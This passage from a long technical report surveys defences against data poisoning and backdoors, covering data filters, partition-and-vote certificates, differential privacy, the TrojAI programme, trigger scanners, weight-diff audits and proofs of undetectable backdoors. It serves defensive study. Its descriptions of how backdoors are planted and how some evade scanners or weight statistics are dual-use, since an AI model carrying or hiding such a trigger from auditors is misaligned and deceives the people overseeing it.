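The ranges cover four datasets. The designers of the word-count method made the comparison and chose attacks that suit it, but the results are still a good reason not to assume that a defense that works on images will work on other kinds of data. Researchers continue to adapt spectral signatures beyond images. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for instance, applies them to models that process computer code.

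### Tracing a behaviour back to its samples

The most direct way to find out whether a training item caused a behaviour is to retrain the model without it, but doing this for each of 10,000 items would take 10,000 training runs. Influence functions, as *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains, estimate the result without retraining. The standard formula is

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

The term ∇L(train) describes how the loss on the training item changes with each weight, and ∇L(test) does the same for the output being investigated. H measures how sharply the average training loss curves, and so how hard it is to move the weights in each direction. If the output is a bad answer, a strongly negative value means the item made that answer more likely. A language model has too many weights for anyone to compute H⁻¹ exactly, so all practical versions approximate it.

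In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) used influence scores to clean fine-tuning data for models that summarise documents. They fine-tuned a model on the suspect data, measured each item's average influence on 1,000 clean documents, and checked the items with the largest influence in either direction for reversed sentiment, toxic language, factual errors and bias. The method works only if poisoned items have unusually large influence. Computing the scores for a model with 400 million parameters took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

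Between 85% and 92% of the items the method flagged were poisoned. This precision depends on the high poison rates in the tests, which ranged from 2.5% to 50%. A filter with 90% recall and 90% precision when 10% of the data is poisoned would have only about 7.5% precision if 0.1% were poisoned.

A developer who has already seen a bad answer can try to trace it to the training examples that caused it. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), researchers poisoned 5% of a set of 5,000 instructions and traced a triggered answer back to the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision by comparing the model's internal representations. Methods that rely on gradients, which determine how each example adjusts the model's weights, did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. *IF-GUIDE*, however, reports that influence functions, which use gradients, outperform methods that compare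 representations. A developer could test which works better on its own model by planting a few known, harmless samples and trying to recover them. Both approaches require a prompt that produces the bad answer, which the developer usually doesn't have before training.

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids that requirement by looking only at how each example would change the model's output layer. It measures this on the model before fine-tuning, so the developer doesn't need a trial version either. The researchers argue that a clean example mostly reinforces a few directions the model already uses, while a poisoned one has to teach both the task and the trigger, which spreads its effect over more directions. An example's score rises as its effect spreads more evenly across directions. The method caught every poisoned sample in 16 tests with 10% of the data poisoned, although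 all the attacks planted the same response. Judging by its published scores, it also discarded about 9% of the clean examples on one set of questions.

The program took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, one machine could check a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples in under ten minutes, but 100 million documents would take three to eight weeks, or more if they were longer than the short questions used in the tests.

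### Review by a language model

A language model can check each item against written criteria and flag the ones that look wrong. This method doesn't require a trial model or knowledge of the trigger, but the model has to read the whole dataset. For 100 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, that is 100 billion tokens. The criteria can cover accuracy, safety and whether the answer fits the request, so this method suits checking the recorded actions of agents.

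This approach works when an attack can be detected from a single item. In tests by Li and colleagues, a rival filter called VDC used vision-language models to check whether images matched their text. It caught 98% of the poison in an attack that added a visible patch to images, but none in another attack whose image-text pairs looked plausible. Across all 19 attacks, it caught 46.9% of the poison on average and wrongly removed 23.0% of the clean items.

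*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar problem with text. The researchers screened the data with a language model, using criteria that included safety, confidentiality and relevance to the task, and also tried three anomaly detectors. Most set-ups found no poisoned examples, because the examples read like ordinary questions and answers on the subject. Draganov and colleagues (2026) found that none of 11 data-level defences reliably removed diffuse bias from instruction data, and they recommend adding provenance checks and audits of the trained model.

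## Training methods that limit the effect of any one sample

The defences in this section change the training to limit how much a few samples can affect the model, whatever those samples contain. Unlike filters, they leave the poison in the dataset and don't depend on a guess about what it looks like. Some are certified defences, which come with a proof that up to a stated number of poisoned samples cannot change a given prediction.

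### Means, medians and clipping

The idea comes from robust statistics. Adding 10 planted values of 100 to 1,000 genuine measurements of 0 moves the mean from 0 to about 0.99, and planted values of 10,000 would move it to about 99. The median, which is the middle value in sorted order, stays at 0 in both cases, and does so as long as the genuine values outnumber the planted ones.

In ordinary training, each update to the weights averages the adjustments from all the examples in a batch, so a single very large adjustment can dominate. Clipping shrinks any adjustment that exceeds a set limit. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes early experiments by Hong and colleagues in which poisoned examples produced larger adjustments than clean ones, which would explain why clipping helped.

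Unusual data can also be genuine. If 990 of the measurements are 0 and the other 10 really are 100, the true average is 1, but the median is 0. A higher clipping limit keeps more of the rare genuine data but gives poison more influence. Halder and colleagues analyse this trade-off mathematically. The best limit depends on the poison rate, which a developer doesn't know.

A robust average also works only if most of the samples that affect a weight are clean, which may not be true when the attacker is planting a backdoor. In the toy spam filter, the attacker supplied every message that affected the mark's weight.

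### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned the same intuition into a proof for classifiers of any kind:

1. Split the training data into parts by a fixed rule that looks only at the sample itself. For pictures, they added up the pixel values and used the remainder after dividing by the number of parts. An attacker who adds samples therefore can't push honest ones into different parts.
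2. Train a separate model on each part, with a fixed sample order and random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Give each new input to all the models and return the most common answer.

Adding or removing one sample changes one part, so it can change at most one vote. A vote that moves from the leading answer to the runner-up narrows the lead by two, the most that one vote can. If 250 models vote 160 to 90, the lead is 70, and an attacker would have to add or remove at least 35 samples to reach a tie at 125 each. Replacing a sample counts as a removal plus an addition, because the rule may send the new version to a different part. An attacker who can rewrite existing samples might therefore need only 18.

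The proof holds whatever the samples contain, and the developer can compute the certificate from a dataset that is already poisoned. If the clean version differs from it by fewer samples than the certificate covers, models trained on either version give the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

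More models allow a larger lead, but each model learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of added or removed samples at which half the test images were still both correctly classified and certified.

| Training set | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Samples withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
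| MNIST, 60,000 images | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

A model can learn to recognize digits from 20 examples, but it needs more for photographs. With 250 models, each had only 200 photographs to learn from, and their vote became less accurate and easier to overturn.

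The results were much better when the attacker could change only the labels. Each model could then learn general features from all the pictures and use labels only from its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such models withstood 392 flipped labels with 89.0% accuracy. This method suits a developer who trusts the pictures but not the people hired to label them.

Later methods improve the certificates somewhat, for example by reusing each sample in several models (*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, 2022). There may be little left to gain. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition and vote comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence when it uses the most data-efficient models.

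A developer could also split the data by contributor, keeping all of an account's samples in the same part. The certificate would then be stated in terms of accounts, and each account could affect only one vote, however many samples it contributed. An attacker with many accounts could still affect many votes.

### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy was designed to stop a model from revealing whether any one person's record was in its training data. Training must therefore produce nearly the same range of models with or without that record, which also limits the effect of a poisoned record. The usual method clips each example's adjustment to the weights, as above, and then adds random noise to the total.

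The strength of the guarantee is a number called the privacy budget, written here as b, and a smaller budget means stricter privacy. In its pure form, the guarantee is that changing one sample multiplies the probability of any outcome of training by at most e^b. Changing k samples means taking that step k times, so the limit becomes

e^(k × b)

In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) used differential privacy to bound what an attacker can achieve. With 10 poisoned samples and a privacy budget of 0.1, the attacker can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e¹, or about 2.7. If training on clean data had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing some harmful behaviour, the attacker could raise it to at most 2.7 in 1,000. With 250 poisoned samples and a budget of 1, the factor is e²⁵⁰, a number with 109 digits, which gives no guarantee because a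 probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

Large neural networks are usually trained with a weaker form of privacy, which adds a small probability δ to the limit set by the factor. This extra allowance also grows with the number of poisoned samples. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with a billion parameters, has a budget of 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. One poisoned sequence could multiply the chance of an outcome by up to 7.4, and five by up to about 22,000. Under Ma and colleagues' formula for this weaker form, the guarantee gives no protection once 13 or more sequences are poisoned. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment would fill about 410 sequences.

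### The error no training method can avoid

In the 1980s, theorists began asking how much corruption any learning method could withstand. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant suspected very little, according to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025). Kearns and Li proved him right in the worst case in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*.

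*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) sets out an argument in which two possible truths produce identical data. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 honest examples, and 100 of them show one particular input with the label "safe". An attacker adds 100 copies of that input labelled "unsafe". The developer would have received the same dataset if the truth were "unsafe" and the attacker had planted the "safe" examples. No algorithm can distinguish the two situations from the data, so any fixed answer is wrong in one of them. That input makes up 1% of honest cases, and the attacker needed to poison only 100 of the 10,100 examples, or 0.99%.

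In general, at a poison rate ε, the worst-case error of a method that gives fixed answers is at least about

ε / (1 − ε)

Choosing the rule that best fits the training data already achieves this, given enough examples. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) showed that a method that may answer at random can halve the error, and described an algorithm that does so efficiently if the developer can already find best-fitting rules. In the example, tossing a coin for the disputed input gives an error of 0.5% whichever answer is correct. If the attacker can also choose which honest examples to overwrite, the best possible error rises to about 2ε for fixed answers and 1.5ε for random ones.

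These bounds cover errors on ordinary inputs, so they are of little use for assessing backdoors. They are more informative about errors on a single topic. An outsider had written a fifth of the text about the small company, so ε is 0.2 and the formula gives an error of 25%. This calculation treats the topic as a separate learning task, which is only roughly true of a language model.

### Voting with language models

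Certificates for classifiers don't carry over directly to text generation. A classifier gives one answer from a short list, but in generated text one changed token can alter everything that follows. The same harmless thing can also be said in many ways, so a proof that no word will change may be stricter than necessary.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) certifies two properties of a model's answers. An answer is stable if a given number of poisoned samples can't change any of it, and valid if they can't turn it into a particular harmful output.

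Their largest test used an agent that chooses which software tool to call. They split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a billion-parameter model on each, which took less than two hours on one graphics processor. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. That is close to the highest guarantee possible with 500 models, and well above the 50 to 90 samples used to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 through fine-tuning.

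The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. A certificate can cover a wrong choice. Answering took 150 seconds on one processor instead of 0.3, because all 500 models had to run in turn. Running them in parallel removes the delay but takes far more hardware. Retraining only the last three layers of each model made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 examples.

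The guarantees for free text are much shorter. Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preference comparisons into 20 parts and used them to tune models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Against one poisoned comparison, simple voting guaranteed about the first six tokens of an answer, or four to five words. Against nine, it guaranteed less than one token on average. The guarantees of validity covered more text, at 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned comparison and 8 or 9 tokens against nine comparisons.

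Voting worked better in practice than its proofs guarantee. The team poisoned 10% of the comparisons, far more than any certificate covered, to get a chosen subject such as Tesla into the answers. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model but at most 5.7% of the time against the vote, plausibly because each of the 20 models learned from only a twentieth of the poisoned samples. The team didn't design the attack to beat a vote, though, so an attacker who expected one might do better.

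All of this protects only fine-tuning data. Every model in the vote starts from the same pretrained checkpoint, and a backdoor in that checkpoint could corrupt all the votes at once. Extending the method to pretraining looks impractical because withstanding 250 added documents would take more than 500 models, even if they voted unanimously. By the Chinchilla rule, 260 billion tokens suit a model with 13 billion parameters. Splitting them among 500 models would leave each with 520 million tokens, which suit a model with only 26 million parameters.

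### Private training with language models

Differential privacy is now used at a larger scale. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for it, reports private fine-tuning of models with several billion parameters across thousands of machines and the pretraining of VaultGemma.

Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, tested whether it stops a backdoor. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether film reviews were positive, using 67,349 records, some of them poisoned. These are the attack success rates:

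| Poisoned records | Ordinary training | Private, budget of 8 | Private, budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

The stricter budget cost up to 7.6 percentage points of accuracy and the looser one up to 2.0, for nearly the same protection.

Waheed and colleagues point out that protection fades as the poisoned group grows, as the theory predicts. But the theory can't explain the success against 67 records. With a budget of 1, it allows that many records to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e⁶⁷, which is too large to rule anything out. The 2.0% is therefore an experimental result against one simple attack, and no proof supports it. Earlier evidence was also mixed. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) describes one study with unpromising results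 on backdoors and another, by Jagielski and Oprea, which concluded that differential privacy is not in itself a defence against poisoning.

Judging reviews is also an easy task. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports that on mathematics, a harder task, private fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B cut accuracy by 67% to 91%. VaultGemma's developers compare its performance to non-private models from about five years earlier. On a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, while a non-private Google model of the same size scored 39.8%.

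Limiting the influence of every sample also reduces what a model learns from honest ones. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles that were newer than its pretraining data. When the model wrote about recent AI products and related topics, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with a privacy budget of 16, and 31.6% with a budget of 8. The original model, which had never seen the articles, scored 32.9%, so the model trained at the strictest setting had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics.

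In a further experiment, Ramesh and colleagues varied how often facts appeared in the training data and found that a privately trained model learned a fact only if it appeared several times. Under stricter privacy budgets, the model didn't learn the facts even at the highest frequencies they tried. A developer therefore can't make a model ignore whatever only a few documents say and still have it learn facts that few documents mention. Private training is easier to justify for data such as user ratings, where the developer wants to learn what many people agree on and loses little by ignoring what a single account adds.

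## Testing a finished model for hidden behaviour

Filters and robust training require access to the training data. A company that downloads a model doesn't have that access, and a developer whose filters missed something may not know where in the data to look, so both have to examine the finished model.

Ordinary benchmarks are a poor way to find hidden behaviour because their questions are unlikely to contain the trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a trigger that is just the current year in the system prompt. A model with that backdoor can pass a standard safety evaluation in one year and start misbehaving when the next year begins.

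Asking a model more questions does little to help testers find a hidden trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and a tester trying a million a second would need about four years to try them all. The tester also has to recognise the bad behaviour when it appears. A test that scores only the model's replies would miss the hidden command that Pallakonda and colleagues planted, even if the test included the trigger.

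Other tests look for evidence of a backdoor without relying on luck. They differ in what the tester must have:

| Test | What the tester needs | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics on the weights | The weights, plus similar models already known to be clean or poisoned | A probability that the model has a backdoor |
| Trigger inversion | Usually the weights, and often a guess about the trigger's form or the behaviour | A candidate trigger to try out |
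| Comparison with the base model | Usually the weights of both models, and sometimes clean fine-tunes of the same base | Words or topics that the fine-tuning affected |
| Internal activations | The weights, and prompts to run through the model | Inputs that the model processes unusually |
| Questioning | Access through an API is enough for simple versions | Examples of the behaviour, or hints about it |

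A customer who can reach a model only through an API can question it but can't run most of the other tests.

### The TrojAI programme

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called TrojAI to develop detectors for backdoors, which the programme calls trojans. The programme started in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluators trained 19,264 models for the tests, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from tiny malware detectors to language models.

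In each round, research teams received labelled models to develop their detectors. They sent the finished detectors to NIST, which ran them on models the teams had never seen, using machines cut off from the internet. The teams therefore couldn't tune a detector to the test models or inspect those models by hand.

The evaluators also had to make sure that detectors were finding backdoors and not just bad models. A clean classifier can look tampered with if it is badly trained and often confuses two road signs, or if it makes mistakes on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool it. The evaluators therefore made their models as accurate and as resistant to such inputs as they reasonably could, but false positives were still a major problem throughout the programme.

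#### Statistics on the weights

One approach examines a model's weights without running the model. A program computes statistics for each layer, such as the average weight, the largest weight and the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns. A classifier then learns from models labelled as clean or backdoored which combinations of these statistics tend to go with a backdoor.

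Reese and colleagues report results for one such detector over seven rounds. They score it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Type of model | AUC in each round |
|---|---|
| Malware detection | 0.99, 0.99, 0.72 |
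| Reinforcement learning | 0.99, 0.95 |
| Text processing | 0.95 |
| Object detection in images | 0.75 |

Malware detection produced both the best and the worst scores, so a good result on one set of models doesn't guarantee a good result on another set that does a similar job. The detector could also be confidently wrong. In the worst malware round, it scored 0.97 on a measure that penalises confident mistakes, where lower is better. Answering "50%" for every model would have scored better, at 0.69, even though the detector ranked the models better than chance.

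Weight analysis got worse at detecting backdoors as models grew. In a small model, a backdoor requires fairly large changes to a few weights, but a large model can spread it over many small changes that look like normal variation. Spare capacity also matters, because a network that needs nearly all its weights for a hard task has few left to hold a backdoor, while a big network with an easy task has many weights that hardly matter. A larger model also yields more summary numbers, so the classifier needs more example models to learn which numbers are informative. When Reese and colleagues kept the dataset and type of trigger fixed, detection fell as model size rose, although they caution that the models also differed in design.

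Newer work has found a similar decline in language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a detector of poisoned LoRA adapters whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

#### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input that would activate a backdoor. For an image classifier, the program looks for a small change δ that pushes many different pictures x into the same class t, by minimising

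average loss(x + δ, t) + λ × size(δ)

where λ sets how strongly the search prefers small changes. It repeats the search for each class and compares the results. If most classes require a change to half the picture but one requires only a small patch, that patch may be a trigger.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. A plausible reason is that it tests what the model does. Extra weights can hide the statistical traces of a backdoor, but the trigger still has to work, so a search can still find it. However, the search takes far more computation and needs an assumption about what triggers look like. For example, a search for small patches is poorly suited to a trigger that tints the whole picture.

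The search can also find a trigger in a model that nobody attacked. If nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, a classifier may learn to rely on the grass, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans. A working trigger therefore proves that the model has a weakness, which the developer has good reason to fix, but not that anyone attacked it.

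#### The verdict on language models

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security challenge. There are too many possible text inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Outputs are also harder to check, because a language model can produce almost any text, while an image classifier has only a short list of classes. Khilar cites a public competition in which such searches recovered only about 16% of the planted triggers, roughly as many as sampling sentences at random.

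The programme had much less evidence about large language models than about other kinds, because they made up only 194 of its 19,264 models. The biggest had 9 billion parameters. In the two rounds on detecting backdoors in these models, the teams had 11 and 12 examples to learn from, compared with 1,656 in one round on models that classify the sentiment of text. This made those two rounds hard for any detector that learns from examples. But having more examples wouldn't make it easier to search all possible text, so newer methods try to narrow the search.

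### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, published a scanner that gets its list of candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the team found that poisoned models reproduced the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

1. Collect leaked text. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks each next token.
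2. Find fragments that recur in the output. A trigger is likely to be among them because it appears in every poisoned example.
3. Place each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and measure how the model processes them.
4. Test the ten most suspicious candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its output drastically.

The third step combines three signals. The first is attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the poisoned models, the words of the prompt drew very little on the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately. The second is entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread over the possible continuations. Eight equally likely continuations have an entropy of 3 bits and a single certain one has 0, so entropy falls towards 0 when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The third is how unlikely the model's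 normal answer becomes when the candidate trigger is present.

The team tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models and 13 clean ones, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the poisoned models, the trigger produced a fixed reply, and the scanner detected 36 of them (88%). Its detection rate ranged from 4 of 6 copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to all 12 copies of Phi-4-mini. The other six poisoned models wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner detected five of them. It flagged none of the clean models.

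Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner doesn't always have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful responses. How much this helps depends on the model, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a backdoor to require a closer match to its trigger.

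These are good results for a method that needs neither a clean copy of the model nor prior knowledge of the trigger, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The last step also needs a way to measure the change in output. The team used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so a different behaviour might need its own measure.

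All the backdoors in the tests also came from fine-tuning. A model may memorise a few hundred poisoned documents scattered through billions of pages less strongly than a small fine-tuning set, and the tests don't show whether the scanner would find that kind of poison. Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, works best on fixed replies, and hasn't been tried on models that handle images or sound. The company advises using it as one of several defences.

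### When the trigger is a topic

A trigger that is a topic may have no fixed wording for the scanner to find. In September 2026, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai examined this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, using a model whose trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. They let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one had anything to do with the backdoor. It was a question about the title of one of the books, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor.

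This result shows that a working backdoor can leave almost no trace in a model's free samples. One related text in 512 would hardly stand out in a search for recurring fragments. The team didn't run Microsoft's full scanner, which samples in many different ways, so the result doesn't directly measure the scanner's error rate.

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method looks for unusual activations. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it on around 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match those of the suspect model. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing but not its backdoor. The auditor then runs new prompts through both models and adds up the remaining differences over all layers:

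score(x) = Σ ‖activations of the clean model on x − activations of the suspect on x‖

The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. For the Harry Potter model, prompts about the books scored about six standard deviations above the normal level, and prompts expressing obsession with a fictional franchise scored about three above. Neither group activated the backdoor, but together they hint at its trigger. Prompts with the real trigger stood out in all eight backdoored models tested, though an auditor wouldn't normally have such prompts.

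The method produces a ranking for a person to interpret. A cutoff at the highest 5% would select about 26 of the 518 groups even in a clean model. A high score can also come from ordinary training. In Qwen2.5, a publicly released Chinese model, politically sensitive topics about China ranked first, and the researchers say they can't tell from their comparison whether anyone installed that behaviour deliberately.

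The team had also included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain them. But if the trigger is an arbitrary string, no ordinary prompt is close to it, so the ranking is unlikely to reveal it. The choice of clean model also affects the scores. When the team used a Llama model to check two poisoned Qwen models, prompts with the real trigger scored 3 to 4 standard deviations above normal, down from 8 to 10 with a Qwen model. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Each audit requires a new fine-tuning run.

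### Reading what fine-tuning changed

If a suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public model, an auditor can subtract the public model's weights from the suspect model's. The difference contains every change the fine-tuning made and is much easier to interpret than the full weights of an unfamiliar model.

Khilar's method, published in November 2026, uses this difference to read a trigger without running the suspect. For every token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the weight changes in the early layers act on that token. The raw ranking is almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Even two unrelated clean fine-tunes produced rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in at least five clean fine-tunes:

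z = (score in the suspect − average score in the clean models) / standard deviation in the clean models

In two small language models, one of which has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. An auditor who knows one token of a trigger phrase can guess and test the rest much faster than one who starts from nothing.

The method has been tested only on models well below a billion parameters and on an artificial question-answering task. Khilar tested attackers who knew the statistic, and some could hide the trigger from it without weakening the backdoor. The backdoor also works without the weight changes that the method examines. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

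*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several methods of this kind on the same backdoors, which the researchers planted in a model with 4 billion parameters. The best method used the weights, and in 11 of 12 settings its top ten words included one that named the hidden behaviour. On ordinary backdoors, comparing the two models' output probabilities worked about as well. That method relies on the backdoor slightly changing the model's output even without the trigger, and it failed when the researchers had trained the model to avoid this. The weight-based methods still worked on those models but failed on backdoors designed to evade them, so an auditor has reason to use both approaches.

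Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which searches for the trigger itself, ranked it just as high in the control models. It had found a phrase the model learned to recognise, and such a phrase might be harmless, such as a product name or a standard greeting. The auditor still has to try the phrase and see whether the model misbehaves.

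A language model can help interpret these differences. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) reports a test on a backdoor that made a small coding model send web requests to the wrong address. A program summarised the weight changes on one page, and a language model compared that page with a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. The language model flagged 40 of 47 poisoned models and 7 of 320 clean ones, a false positive rate of 2.2%. If one fine-tuned model in a thousand were poisoned, only about one flag in 27 would be correct.

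The reviewer found none of 48 poisoned LoRA adapters by reading the weights, a method that avoids running a suspicious model. When it instead received a comparison of the two models' outputs on six ordinary tasks, it found 41 of the 48 adapters and 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models.

### Probing and questioning the model

If an auditor already has examples of the bad behaviour, a simple classifier called a probe can learn to recognise it from the model's activations. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an experiment in which probes accurately distinguished sleeper agents' normal and malicious behaviour. They point out that this kind of method requires prompts that activate the backdoor, which an auditor rarely has.

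A reliable sign of a backdoor may play little part in making it work. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a known, harmless trigger. They split the models' activations into many features and looked for ones that responded only to the trigger. Some features did so almost perfectly, but switching them off often left the backdoor working. Those features could still be useful for detecting triggered inputs.

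Auditors can also question a model directly, or have another AI system do it. Unlike a benchmark, this allows the questioner to follow up on a strange answer. It still depends on the questions coming close to the trigger, and a poisoned model may be unable to describe its own backdoor. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its trigger. This requires permission and computing power to train the model further, so ordinary API customers can't do it.

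An auditor may know what behaviour to look for but not what would trigger it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer the trigger from the behaviour in cases where the trigger was a concept, such as a particular year. They found changes to the model's activations that produced the behaviour, then looked for concepts those changes resembled. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

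AI auditors have had mixed results. In earlier experiments by Bulut, a leading language model was given the weights of small models and a workspace for analysing them. When shown a poisoned model alongside a clean one, it identified the poisoned model in all 17 pairs, but when it judged models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17 poisoned ones. Having a clean model for comparison helps a great deal, but someone who downloads a model usually doesn't have one.

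### What no test can find

In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. A backdoor is undetectable in this sense if, for every test D that a computer can run in a reasonable time, the difference

|P(D flags the backdoored model) − P(D flags a clean model)|

is too small to be of any use.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes two ways to hide a backdoor. The first uses digital signatures, like the ones that protect a dataset's list of checksums. The model misbehaves only when the input contains a valid signature, which nobody can produce without the private key, so a tester who can only send queries will never find such an input. The second hides the backdoor even from someone who can read every weight. It applies to certain simple networks that begin with randomly chosen numbers.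 The attacker chooses numbers with a secret pattern, and detecting that pattern would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer.

Both constructions require the attacker to control the training itself. Someone who plants poisoned web pages supplies only some of the data, and the developer's own program chooses the random numbers and computes the weights. Khilar describes an argument by Kaneko that this difference is important. A backdoor needs a way of recognising its trigger, which a model poisoned through data must learn from examples. Poisoned data can't install a method that is too hard to learn, and an auditor with the weights should be able to reconstruct any method that is easy enough to learn.

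The theorem is therefore most relevant to downloaded models, because a dishonest publisher controls the training. According to Khilar, later work extended the results to image models for auditors who can read the weights, and showed that for one class of deep networks even unlimited computing power wouldn't help the auditor. These proofs rule out a detector that catches every possible backdoor, but the backdoors attackers actually use may still be detectable. The scanners above found many backdoors that researchers had planted through fine-tuning.

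### What a clean scan supports

A clean scan lowers the probability that a model is poisoned, and the size of the drop depends on how likely the scanner was to catch the attack in question. Let p be the probability of a backdoor before the scan, r the scanner's recall and f its false positive rate. After a clean result, the probability is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor and uses a scanner with 88% recall and no false positives, the rates Microsoft measured for backdoors that produce fixed replies. A clean result lowers the chance to about 0.12%. But if half of the plausible attacks are of a kind the scanner can't detect, its overall recall is 44%, and a clean result lowers the chance only to about 0.56%. If the only plausible attacker designed the backdoor to evade this scanner, the chance may stay close to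 1%.

The recall in this calculation should be measured on a model similar to the one under test. The developer could plant the harmless backdoors that Zhang and colleagues proposed for checking persistence, vary their triggers and behaviours, and count how many the scanner finds. Scanning models fine-tuned on the same trigger phrases without the planted behaviour would give the false positive rate. As with data filters, a second test is more valuable if it looks for different evidence.

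A clean scan is good evidence against the kinds of backdoor that the scanner has caught in similar models. It is weak evidence against backdoors triggered by a topic if the scanner looks for fixed phrases, and against backdoors planted through pretraining data if its makers tested it only on fine-tuned models. The result applies only to the exact weights the auditor scanned.

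## What to do when a model may be poisoned

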